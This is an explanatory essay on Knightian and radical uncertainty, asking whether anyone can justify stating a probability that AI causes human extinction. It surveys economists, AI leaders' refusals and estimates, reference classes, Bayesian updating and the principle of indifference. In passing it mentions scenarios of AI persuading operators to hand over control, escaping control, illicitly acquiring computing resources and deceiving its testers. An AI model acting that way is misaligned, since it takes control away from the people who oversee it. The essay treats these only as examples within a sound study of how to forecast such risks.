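# Knightian and radical uncertainty as reasons to decline to state a probability of AI catastrophe

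## What is uncertainty that cannot be given a probability?

Many people who work on AI or write about it state a probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This figure is usually called p(doom), and estimates of it differ enormously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites two from a list on Wikipedia: above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics who left Google to speak freely about those dangers. Some economists, philosophers, AI researchers and company heads decline to give a figure. They hold that nobody knows enough to justify one, and that stating one misleads. Their opponents reply that anyone who acts on the matter, or decides not to act, already relies on a probability without stating it.

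In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished chances that people can measure from uncertainty that they cannot, and John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937. Economists have argued ever since about whether the distinction is real.

### Two meanings of probability

Much of the argument depends on what a speaker means by "probability". If a fair die is thrown many times, about one throw in six comes up six. That 1/6 is a frequency, a share of cases in a long series. When a forecaster puts a candidate's chance of winning next month's election at 70%, the election will happen only once, so the 70% expresses the forecaster's own confidence rather than a frequency. This is called a credence, a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. According to the HET Website, a history of economic thought, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey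 argued in 1926 that all probability is of this personal kind. Two forecasters can then hold different credences about the same election without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

In practice people use frequencies to arrive at credences. An election forecaster may look up how often candidates with a similar lead in the polls have won, and start from that share. Those past cases form a reference class. The forecaster has to choose which class to use, and the choice can change the estimate, because candidates who led the polls may have a quite different record from candidates whose party already held office.

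People want probabilities mostly to make decisions. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A game that pays £30 on a six and costs £3 on any other throw is worth (1/6 × £30) − (5/6 × £3), or £2.50 a throw. The probabilities can be credences or frequencies, but they must be numbers. By this measure, a precaution that costs £1 and would certainly prevent a loss of £100 is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 1%. Someone who will not say whether the probability is above or below 1% has to choose in some other way.

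A p(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It cannot be a frequency, because there are no past AI catastrophes of that size to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it, and that "doom" may cover extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as "a family of endpoints" and includes a separate branch in its calculation for a gradual loss of human control with no single disaster. Deadlines also vary. So two people who both say 10% may have different events in mind, and people who give different numbers may still agree on how likely each event is.

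### Chances that an insurer can pool

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all. If every competitor knew the chances it faced, it would treat its losses as one more cost, and competition would eliminate the profit. Profit therefore had to depend on something businesses could not calculate. To identify it, Knight sorted probability judgments by how people reach them.

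A priori probability comes from reasoning alone. Anyone can calculate the chance of a six with a perfect die, and Knight thought it would be "merely ridiculous" to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. Statistical probability comes from counting. Nobody can deduce what share of a city's buildings will burn down next year, but an insurer can count past fires in similar buildings. Knight called the remaining cases estimates, judgments for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the factory. The manufacturer does some sums, but the decision is so specific to this firm at this moment that no table of similar cases can show how often such a judgment goes wrong.

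The difference mattered to an economist because insurance depends on pooling. Some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but in a nearly constant proportion, so the producer treats the breakage as a fixed cost, like wages. Fire insurance likewise gives building owners a fixed cost. Nobody knows whose building will burn, but total losses are steady enough to divide into premiums. Pooling requires cases that are similar enough to group. Throws of a die are perfectly alike and fires are roughly alike, but the manufacturer's judgment doesn't belong to any group of similar cases. In the next chapter, Knight reserved the word "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. In his theory, profit goes to those who bear the uncertainty.

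Knight hedged this more than the way people cite him suggests. Lloyd's of London used something close to guesswork to insure against the postponement of a coronation or guarantee the weather in a place that had no records. Knight observed that the premiums still covered the losses if the guesses were competent and cautious, because errors about unrelated matters tend to cancel. So uniqueness alone does not make a venture uninsurable. He identified moral hazard as a second obstacle, because the result of a business decision depends on the person who makes it, whom no insurer can inspect or control. He also regarded the boundary between statistical probability and estimates as a matter of degree.

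Knight also insisted that the manufacturer does form a probability judgment and acts on it. Where only a single case is at issue, he saw "no difference for conduct" between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. This applies directly to AI, since human extinction could happen only once. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a unique judgment is correct, but he did not think that people lack credences about unique events. Someone who cites him in declining to state a p(doom) therefore has good support for the claim that nobody can measure the chance, but rather little for the claim that nobody can have a credence about it.

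Scholars still disagree about what Knight meant by uncertainty. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that he accepted personal probabilities for everything and used "uncertainty" only for situations in which insurance markets collapse. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, reply that people must work out what the possible outcomes are before they can attach probabilities to them. On their reading, Knight's uncertainty arises when people cannot do this. Fire insurance doesn't have this problem, because everyone agrees on what "the house burns down" means. Their reading somewhat stretches Knight's phrase about "classifying instances", which in context seems to concern grouping similar cases more than listing possible outcomes. But Knight did mention occurrences too revolutionary and unexpected to count as errors of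 judgment.

Knightian uncertainty now usually means a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot measure or derive their probabilities.

### The same number on thinner evidence

The best-known examples come from Keynes's 1937 article *The General Theory of Employment*. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He wrote that "[w]e simply do not know" about matters he did consider uncertain, such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the place of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970.

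The copper example shows that a long record of data does not by itself turn uncertainty into risk. We have decades of copper prices, but the price in twenty years depends on undiscovered mines and uses not yet invented, and nothing guarantees that future prices will have the same spread as past ones.

Keynes added that people still have to act, and that they behave as if they had properly calculated the expected value of their choices. He described three habits that let them do this: treating the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, assuming that current prices and opinions already sum up what is coming, and copying the majority. He thought all three were flimsy and liable to collapse suddenly. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives an AI example of the first habit, the inference that AI will not bring horrific harm because past innovations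 did not. A person who refuses to state a probability can still rely on that habit.

Sixteen years earlier, in *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes had developed an idea that is probably more useful for AI than the famous list. He distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight because the conclusion then rests on more evidence. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds them in a proportion you don't know. Your credence that the next ball will be white is 1/2 for both. For the second urn, it comes from the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probabilities when there is no reason to choose between them. The credences are equal even though you know more about the first urn, a contrast Daniel Ellsberg later used in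 a well-known test of how people choose. A 10% credence in AI catastrophe could likewise rest on a few theoretical arguments or on years of tests and near misses, and you could not tell which from the figure alone.

Keynes returned to the idea in 1936, in a footnote explaining that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable" and referring the reader to his earlier chapter on weight. Jochen Runde's *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) starts from this footnote. In the chapter, Keynes admitted that he often could not tell which of two bodies of evidence was larger, that he had no rule for when to stop gathering evidence and act, and that he doubted the theory had much practical importance. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports a further difficulty that Runde raised. New evidence may reveal that one knew less than one had supposed, and it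 is then odd to say that the weight has increased. A laboratory is in roughly that position when its model shows an ability that no one had tested for. Low weight is a good reason to attach a warning to a probability, but withholding the probability requires further argument.

### Outcomes that nobody can list

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the British economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, redrew the old boundary between risk and uncertainty. They call uncertainty resolvable if a person can remove it by looking something up, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, or can represent it by a known probability distribution, as with roulette. The rest is radical uncertainty, which no probability distribution can represent, often because nobody can yet imagine some of the outcomes. It includes ignorance, vagueness, ambiguity and badly defined problems. It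 also includes "black swans", Nassim Taleb's name for surprises that nobody could have anticipated, but not rare, well-defined events such as a long losing streak at roulette. Kay and King are mostly interested in cases between these two extremes.

Their examples are not equally good. In an article about the book, Kay points out that people widely expected a pandemic, but says it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. Part of the difficulty is that the question is so specific. Someone could use the record of earlier pandemics to give a rough chance of a new one in a given decade. Kay also calls it meaningless to say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania with probability 0.7, since either it is or it is not (the capital is Harrisburg). That holds if probability means frequency, but as a credence, 0.7 means that the speaker thinks Philadelphia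 is the capital but is far from sure.

Kay and King recommend asking "What is going on here?" instead of estimating a probability. One of their examples is Barack Obama's decision in 2011 to approve the raid on a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. Obama's advisers gave him widely different odds that bin Laden was there, and Kay and King think these odds were little help. They think a decision-maker should look for the account that best explains the evidence, base a plan on it, and check that the plan would still work if the account proved wrong. This seems sensible, but it does not quite eliminate credences, since a decision-maker can be more or less confident of having understood what is going on.

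"We do not know" can also mean different things depending on what is missing. In Knightian uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes and lack only the probabilities. Whether AI will have caused human extinction by 2100 is an example. Extinction is a definite biological event that either happens or does not, but nobody has a way to measure the chance that AI will cause it by then.

People can name other outcomes but describe them only in rough terms. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a biological weapon built with the help of AI. That description leaves open what the weapon would be, how anyone would deploy it and how large the losses would be, so a probability for "an AI-assisted biological attack" covers both a local poisoning and a global pandemic. By contrast, doctors know what liver damage from a new drug looks like and how serious it is, and need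 only find out how often it occurs.

Some outcomes have not occurred to anyone yet, so we can only describe where they might come from. For example, once a company releases a model, users may find applications that no developer foresaw, and these could lead to a disaster nobody had considered. Unawareness is the general term for not having conceived of some possible outcomes, or having conceived of them only coarsely. It is not always permanent. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write detailed catastrophe scenarios that identify previously unimagined events, so that insurance underwriters can start to put figures on them.

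They also argue that probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning" when nobody can enumerate the outcomes, because a probability distribution must be defined over a specified set of events. This looks too strong for p(doom), at least if doom means extinction. Humanity either goes extinct or survives, however many unimagined routes lead to extinction, so a person can hold a credence about extinction without listing the routes. Unawareness does undermine the obvious way of reaching that credence, which is to list the routes and add up their chances. The sum has to include the chance of extinction by a route nobody has thought of, and there is very little evidence about how large that chance is.

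### Friedman's objection

Milton Friedman, Knight's most famous successor at the University of Chicago, thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty invalid. "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event," he wrote, in a passage that Kay quotes. If probability is just credence, or personal confidence, then every event has one, because a person can always say how confident they are or show it by choosing between bets. The statistician Leonard Savage derived such probabilities from rules for consistent choice. As Langlois and Cosgel observe, this view makes every uncertainty a risk by definition.

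Kay answers that rational people do not bet on most things, and often just say "I don't know". A simpler objection to Friedman's "as if" is that it lets economists describe behaviour with probabilities without settling whether a given probability has any basis. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. One could certainly get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster asked, "would anyone even contemplate acting on the basis of this numerical magnitude?"

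## Who declines to give a probability of AI catastrophe, and what exactly do they decline?

Elster accepts that someone could state such a number and doubts only that anyone would act on it. People who decline to give a p(doom) differ in what they decline, so an argument that works against one refusal may not work against another.

Suppose a patient asks for the odds of surviving a new disease. One doctor thinks that so few people have had it that any figure would be invented. Another thinks the cases support anything from 20% to 70%, so that picking 45% would be arbitrary. A doctor with a hunch of 40% might still refuse to let the hospital ration beds by it, or might keep it from a patient who would hear it as a death sentence. Refusals to put a number on AI catastrophe divide in much the same way, into four claims:

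- The evidence warrants no credence at all, however rough.
- The evidence warrants only a range. It excludes some numbers but does not favour any one of those that remain.
- A credence cannot justify public policy. People may hold one and act on it in their own affairs, but a government should not restrict others on the strength of it.
- Nobody should announce a number, because the public will take it for something it is not.

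The strongest claim is that the evidence warrants no credence, since anyone who accepts it has no number to announce or use in a policy calculation. Kay and King's account of radical uncertainty leads to this claim if applied to AI, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects, comes close to it. The weaker claims don't imply it. Someone who accepts only a range of 2% to 30% can still support a precaution that would be worth taking at 1%. And a precise Bayesian, who holds that a rational person has one exact credence in every claim they consider, can consistently want to keep that credence out of government and the newspapers.

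### What the refusers have said

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is probably the best-known person to decline. On the podcast Hard Fork in February 2024, he called it nonsense to put a probability on the risk. He pointed out that Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of the same technology, disagree about it, and said he hoped to have a better answer in five years. He was more careful in July 2025, when Lex Fridman asked him for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. He replied that he had no number because one would "imply a level of precision that is not there" (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Lex Fridman Podcast). He added that the risk is "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", and that nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do, how fast they will improve or how controllable they will be.

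Hassabis's word "nonsense" suggests that no credence is warranted. His complaint about precision is a much weaker objection, because a range, or just the words "very roughly", would meet it. He also wants perhaps ten times more research to define the risks more precisely, so he seems to think the number is missing because of a gap in the evidence that research can narrow. That puts him closest to the people who accept only a range, though he has never said what his range is. His argument from the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun is not very good, because a third person who sees two experts disagree should be less confident in either of them but can still have a view.

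Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave a similar answer in August 2026. "It's not zero," she told Fortune, adding that anything beyond that would be guessing. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) reports that she had signed a 2023 statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. She is just as sceptical of Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036. This counts in her favour, because it suggests that her doubts aren't limited to unwelcome forecasts.

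Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is less consistent. In September 2026 he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions are "hurtful", according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). The lack of a scientific basis would be a reason not to believe the figure, but a well-founded figure can hurt people just as much. Huang's example of the harm was young people avoiding college because they fear that AI will take their jobs, which has more to do with forecasts about work than about extinction. He also argues that AI will create jobs and benefit society broadly, which is itself a forecast.

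People who give a range of probabilities do not usually see themselves as declining to answer. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) estimates starting probabilities of extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than 1,600-fold difference, depending on which past cases it uses and how it combines them. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

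Suppose, for example, you think there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%. The average is (0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 30%), or about 3.1%, even though you think the true risk is probably far lower. You still have a single credence in catastrophe, 3.1%, so Bates's warning is about how to present a credence. Someone who holds that the evidence warrants only a range, in the strict sense, would refuse to put odds on the 0.1% and the 30%.

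Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing public policy on forecasts of extinction from AI. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and they think present forecasts are too unreliable to provide one. Although they call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. They have no objection to extinction forecasts as an academic activity, think companies may find them helpful, and do not ask forecasters to stop publishing.

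Other critics object mainly to announcing a probability. After Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that most non-technical people would take this for an expert estimate, although no established field has a track record of predicting such an event. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that a "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI. He tells of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether it would take the form of mainframes or of laptops and game consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have been no help to them. This objection would apply to p(doom)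 even if the number were well founded and everyone understood it.

### What "not zero" excludes

"Not zero" is a statement about probability, even though it sounds noncommittal. It excludes only zero and allows every other value, from one in a trillion up to certainty.

Excluding zero matters in one respect, which is that it leaves a person open to evidence. Under Bayes's rule, a person revises a credence by multiplying it by a factor that depends on how well the claim predicted the new evidence. Zero times any factor is still zero, so someone who starts at zero must stay there, whatever AI systems go on to do.

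Saying only that the chance of extinction isn't zero gives almost no help with a decision, because that is true of both a one-in-a-trillion chance and a 1% chance. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the first amounts to 0.008 expected deaths and the second to 83 million. The chance of an alien invasion isn't zero either, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention such an invasion as a danger that governments reasonably don't worry about much.

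People who decline to give a number usually still indicate roughly how large they think the risk is. Ibrahim thinks it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk, which nobody would say about a one-in-a-trillion chance. Hassabis says the risk is probably "non-negligible", so he thinks it is more likely than not to be above the level he would feel free to ignore. He also seems to think it is below 90%, because he favours going ahead with "cautious optimism" on the grounds that AI could cure diseases and solve energy problems. He therefore gives a rough range, which he could make more useful, without false precision, by saying what level of risk he would consider negligible.

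### People who admit the same ignorance and give a number

Hinton admits to as much ignorance as Hassabis. In a BBC interview in September 2026 he called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford reports. A month earlier he had told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess", according to Scribner. But he still thinks some guesses are better than others. According to a Chinese account of the BBC interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he said it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%. He can consistently hold both views, just as someone who has no idea how many people live in Toronto can still be sure that it is more than a thousand. Hinton's 10% is probably best understood as one number chosen from a range he finds plausible.

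Sources also differ on Hinton's probability and the event it refers to. Wikipedia's list gives 50%, while press reports from 2026 give 10% to 20%. Of those reports, Royle's describes the event as human extinction within three decades, and Scribner's describes it as societal collapse.

When Huang attacked the figure, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything specific and was pointing to a serious risk. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes him as saying that if you heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you would not get on. The comparison works even if the 10% is quite imprecise, because most people would also stay off the bus at 3% or 30%. It would fail if the true chance might just as well be one in a hundred million, since people take buses at odds like that. Hinton's argument therefore depends much more on a lower bound for the risk than on the 10%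 figure.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a far higher number with a similar disclaimer. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, while "not claiming precision". Irving uses the figure to convey that several fundamental debates about AI's future and safety are unresolved, and expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. Irving therefore wants a pause in AI development now.

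Unresolved debates do not by themselves imply a 50% chance of catastrophe. Suppose three independent debates are each evenly balanced. The probability of catastrophe is 12.5% (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) if it requires all three to turn out badly, and 87.5% if one bad answer is enough. To reach 50%, Irving needs a view about how the debates combine, and he does argue for his estimate from AI's capacities and motivations and from what people do about them. His 50% is therefore a judgment about the evidence, but readers could easily mistake it for an expression of ignorance, because the principle of indifference, applied to "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies", also gives 50%.

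Hassabis and Irving describe much the same open questions, but they disagree partly about whether stating a probability implies precision. Hassabis thinks it does, whereas Irving thinks he can give a number while saying that it is imprecise.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers doesn't fit any of the four refusals. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute partly because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He calls himself "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone that a particular position is right. That is a reason not to campaign for a number, but he is willing to reason with numbers. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, that is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

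This calculation doesn't require a p(doom). If 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, a fall from 10% to 9.9% and a fall from 50% to 49.9% both save 8.3 million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8.3 billion). If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, the starting level matters, and from 10% the saving would be only 830,000. Someone with no idea of the total risk can therefore still compare projects by how much they would reduce it. But the 0.1% is also a guess, and probably no easier to support than a guess about the total.

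### Risks that depend on what people choose

Some people decline to give a probability because, they say, the outcome depends on what governments and companies decide, and a single number makes it seem beyond human control. This objection has little to do with uncertainty. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, agrees that the outcome depends on human decisions but gives a number anyway. At a summit in October 2026, he put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, and also said "It depends on what we do next", according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

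A risk that depends on people's choices can still have an overall probability. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the leading companies slow down and 40% if they don't, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. Their overall p(doom) is then (0.3 × 5%) + (0.7 × 40%), or 29.5%. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the 5% and the 40%, because it is choosing between those risks, and has little use for the 29.5%. The dependence on choices is therefore a good reason to ask for a separate probability for each choice, but it does not justify declining to give any probability. An overall p(doom) from the head of an AI company is also odd because it includes a forecast of the speaker's own conduct.

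A refusal may also be tactful. According to 凤凰网, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, a public refusal is weak evidence that the speaker has no credence. There is also social pressure to give a high number. Narayanan and Kapoor think that claiming a high p(doom) has become a way for people in AI safety to show their commitment to the cause.

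## Does the evidence support any particular number?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster could persuade people who doubt a p(doom): count similar past cases, derive the number from a theory, or ask them to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for AI extinction.

### Counting, calculating and guessing

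To estimate a driver's chance of a crash, an insurer looks at the record of a reference class, a group of similar drivers, which it can narrow by age or type of car. The estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it includes, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever left. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that one could still treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI catastrophe, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it, which are the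 main uncertainties. They admit that the difference from other forecasts is "a matter of degree, not kind", because no forecaster ever has a uniquely correct reference class.

A good enough theory can support a probability without a record of past cases. In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, so the only unknown is which bust holds it. Nobody has a theory like that for AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain, and by making further assumptions about the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions tenuous. Even if the assumptions were right, they would not establish whether anyone could control AGI.

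Their example of a risk that people can estimate is an asteroid impact. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to estimate how often a large one should occur. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and ruin agriculture. Together these give a probability for a catastrophe that no human has witnessed, so a lack of precedent does not by itself rule out an estimate.

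A long record isn't enough without the physics, though. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries a similar extrapolation with terrorism. Researchers found that the death tolls of over 13,000 attacks across fifty years follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The curve fits death tolls over three powers of ten and would have to hold for another seven to reach extinction, and a very slight bend in it could make the estimate a thousand times smaller. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and those deaths involved today's systems, whereas people fear future ones. Even the asteroid estimate has a gap, since nobody has data on how likely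 humanity would be to deflect an approaching asteroid.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's judgement also needs a basis in past cases or theory, and that calling it a subjective probability only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They examined the reasons people gave in a large 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk and found speculation that anyone might offer. Forecasters suggested that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave us alone. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares the spread of p(doom) estimates to cardiologists studying the same scans and putting the risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, which would make most patients suspect that the doctors had no method.

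Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, makes a similar complaint through a parody in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that he starts from the overall view of experts, who see about a one in two chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines another expert who surveys the same literature and announces a chance of 0.00001%. He argues that a listener can learn nothing from either number, and that a number only expresses someone's feelings unless real or simulated data constrain it. This is a fair objection to a number given without support, but it is less fair to Ord, because a listener can at least check what most experts think and ask whether they deserve trust on such a question.

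### Unique events and rival precedents

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments constantly face events without a clear precedent. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but officials still have to consider whether the war in Ukraine could become the second. Forecasters can also do quite well on such events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, when some news outlets were still saying there would be no invasion. But these forecasters had a deadline about a year away and could watch the Russian army gather at the border, so their success is weak evidence that people can forecast AI extinction.

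Stating probabilities in advance also has the advantage of limiting how far you can revise them later. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. Under the rules of probability, your credence in extinction after the attack can't exceed your earlier credence divided by the probability you had given to the attack. If you had put extinction at one in a million and the attack at 1%, your new credence could be as high as one in 10,000, a hundredfold increase. If you had put extinction at 10% and the attack at 80%, it could be at most 12.5%. Someone who had only called extinction "very unlikely" could claim afterwards to have expected almost anything. This is a good reason to state numbers, but it doesn't show that either starting number was right.

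Precedents can support almost any starting number, as Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to Tyler Cowen. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But a more intelligent species has also replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and Alexander says the predecessor died out each time, which suggests about 100%. Readers of the forum LessWrong call this trading of precedents "reference class tennis". The evolutionary count is generous, since a species can also disappear by gradually turning into the next one. The invention count is also weak evidence, because hardly any of those inventions could have killed everyone.

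Better statistics don't help much. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to avoid concluding 0% or 100% from a short record, adds one to the number of times the event happened and two to the number of cases. The inventions, at 0 out of 100, then give 1/102, or about 1%, and the species, at 12 out of 12, give 13/14, or about 93%. Someone who thinks AI is mostly like an invention might weight the first figure at 90% and the second at 10%, which gives a p(doom) of about 10%. Weights of 99% and 1% give about 2%. The answer depends mostly on the weights, which no count of past cases can supply.

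This supports the people who refuse to give a number against anyone who claims to have derived a p(doom) from the historical record. It doesn't show that every weighting is equally good, because people can give reasons for thinking that AI resembles one precedent more than another. For example, an AI that makes plans and acts on them resembles a rival species more than a plough or an AI that only answers questions does. Sensible people can weigh these reasons differently. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this is why a government shouldn't rely on them, but a person can form a credence without being able to convince everyone else.

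### Evidence that fits both stories

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay from early 2026, argues that people who start with different credences about AI catastrophe won't converge as they learn more, as they often do on other questions. The essay accepts Bayesian reasoning and assumes a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power, so its argument doesn't depend on the limits of human reasoning.

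Under Bayes's rule, you multiply your old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose an optimist puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) and a pessimist puts it at 90% (9 to 1). If both see evidence that is twenty times more probable in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't, the optimist moves to 51% and the pessimist to 99%. A second piece of evidence just as strong moves the optimist to 95%, and the two nearly agree. Astronomers get evidence like this about asteroids all the time, because each observation of an orbit bears on the chance of an impact. But the optimist and the pessimist about AI both expected humanity to survive this year, so the likelihood ratio for another year of survival is close to 1 and barely changes either estimate.

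Some news may even make a pessimist and an optimist disagree more. The essay's example is a new AI model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. The pessimist may see it as a weapon, while the optimist may expect companies to use it to fix their systems before anyone attacks them.

A commenter on the essay objected that strong evidence is common, and that a patient enough reasoner could settle the argument about AI catastrophe using what we already know about algorithms, economics and geopolitics. The author replied that the amount of evidence makes no difference if both stories predict it equally well. That is correct, but optimists and pessimists often disagree about things that researchers can observe before any catastrophe, such as how often AI models deceive the people who test them. The essay's main example is also weak. It contrasts the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has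 compared building AGI to risky surgery on a dying patient, with Yudkowsky, who compares it to an incoming asteroid. In a footnote the author concedes that Bostrom considers every probability of doom from 1% to 99% and does not claim to know which is right, so the two men mainly disagree about what to do.

The author proposes that the rival camps agree beforehand on an event that would have to precede a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. For example, both camps might agree to raise their p(doom) if AI systems illicitly acquired $100 million of computing resources. So the author seems to think that evidence could one day narrow the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that extinction forecasts could in theory become reliable, though they don't expect this.

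### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Some people try to derive a number from ignorance. Alexander asks whether bloxors are greeblic. Both words are nonsense, so you have no reason to favour yes or no, and he thinks your credence should be 50%. He uses this against Cowen, who says that nobody can foresee AI's effects but also calls extinction a "distant possibility". Alexander argues that if Cowen knew nothing, his credence in extinction would be 50%, and that if his credence is lower, he must know something and should say what he knows.

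The 50% comes from the principle of indifference, which gives different answers for the same evidence depending on how you divide up the possibilities. If the possibilities are "doom" and "no doom", each gets 50%. But you could divide "no doom" into three outcomes: AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten us, it becomes powerful and stays under control, or it escapes control and leaves us alive. Doom is then one of four possibilities and gets 25%. If you instead leave "no doom" whole and divide doom into a virus, a war and a slow loss of control, doom gets 75%.

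The answers can even contradict each other. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, the notes for a course at the University of Pittsburgh, gives the example of something whose colour you don't know. It is either red or not red, so the chance of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue. These add up to 3/2, but the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 1.

Dividing the possibilities as finely as they will go and treating the smallest pieces as equally likely doesn't fix this, because the future has no smallest pieces. The method works for a die, which has six faces and no reason to favour any of them. Alexander illustrates the problem with an alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or kill us all. If you list a hundred possible endings, it would be absurd to conclude that the chance of being killed is only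 1%, because nothing makes the endings equally specific or equally likely. He is right, but the objection also applies to his 50% for a question like AI doom, which treats "doom" and "no doom" as equally likely.

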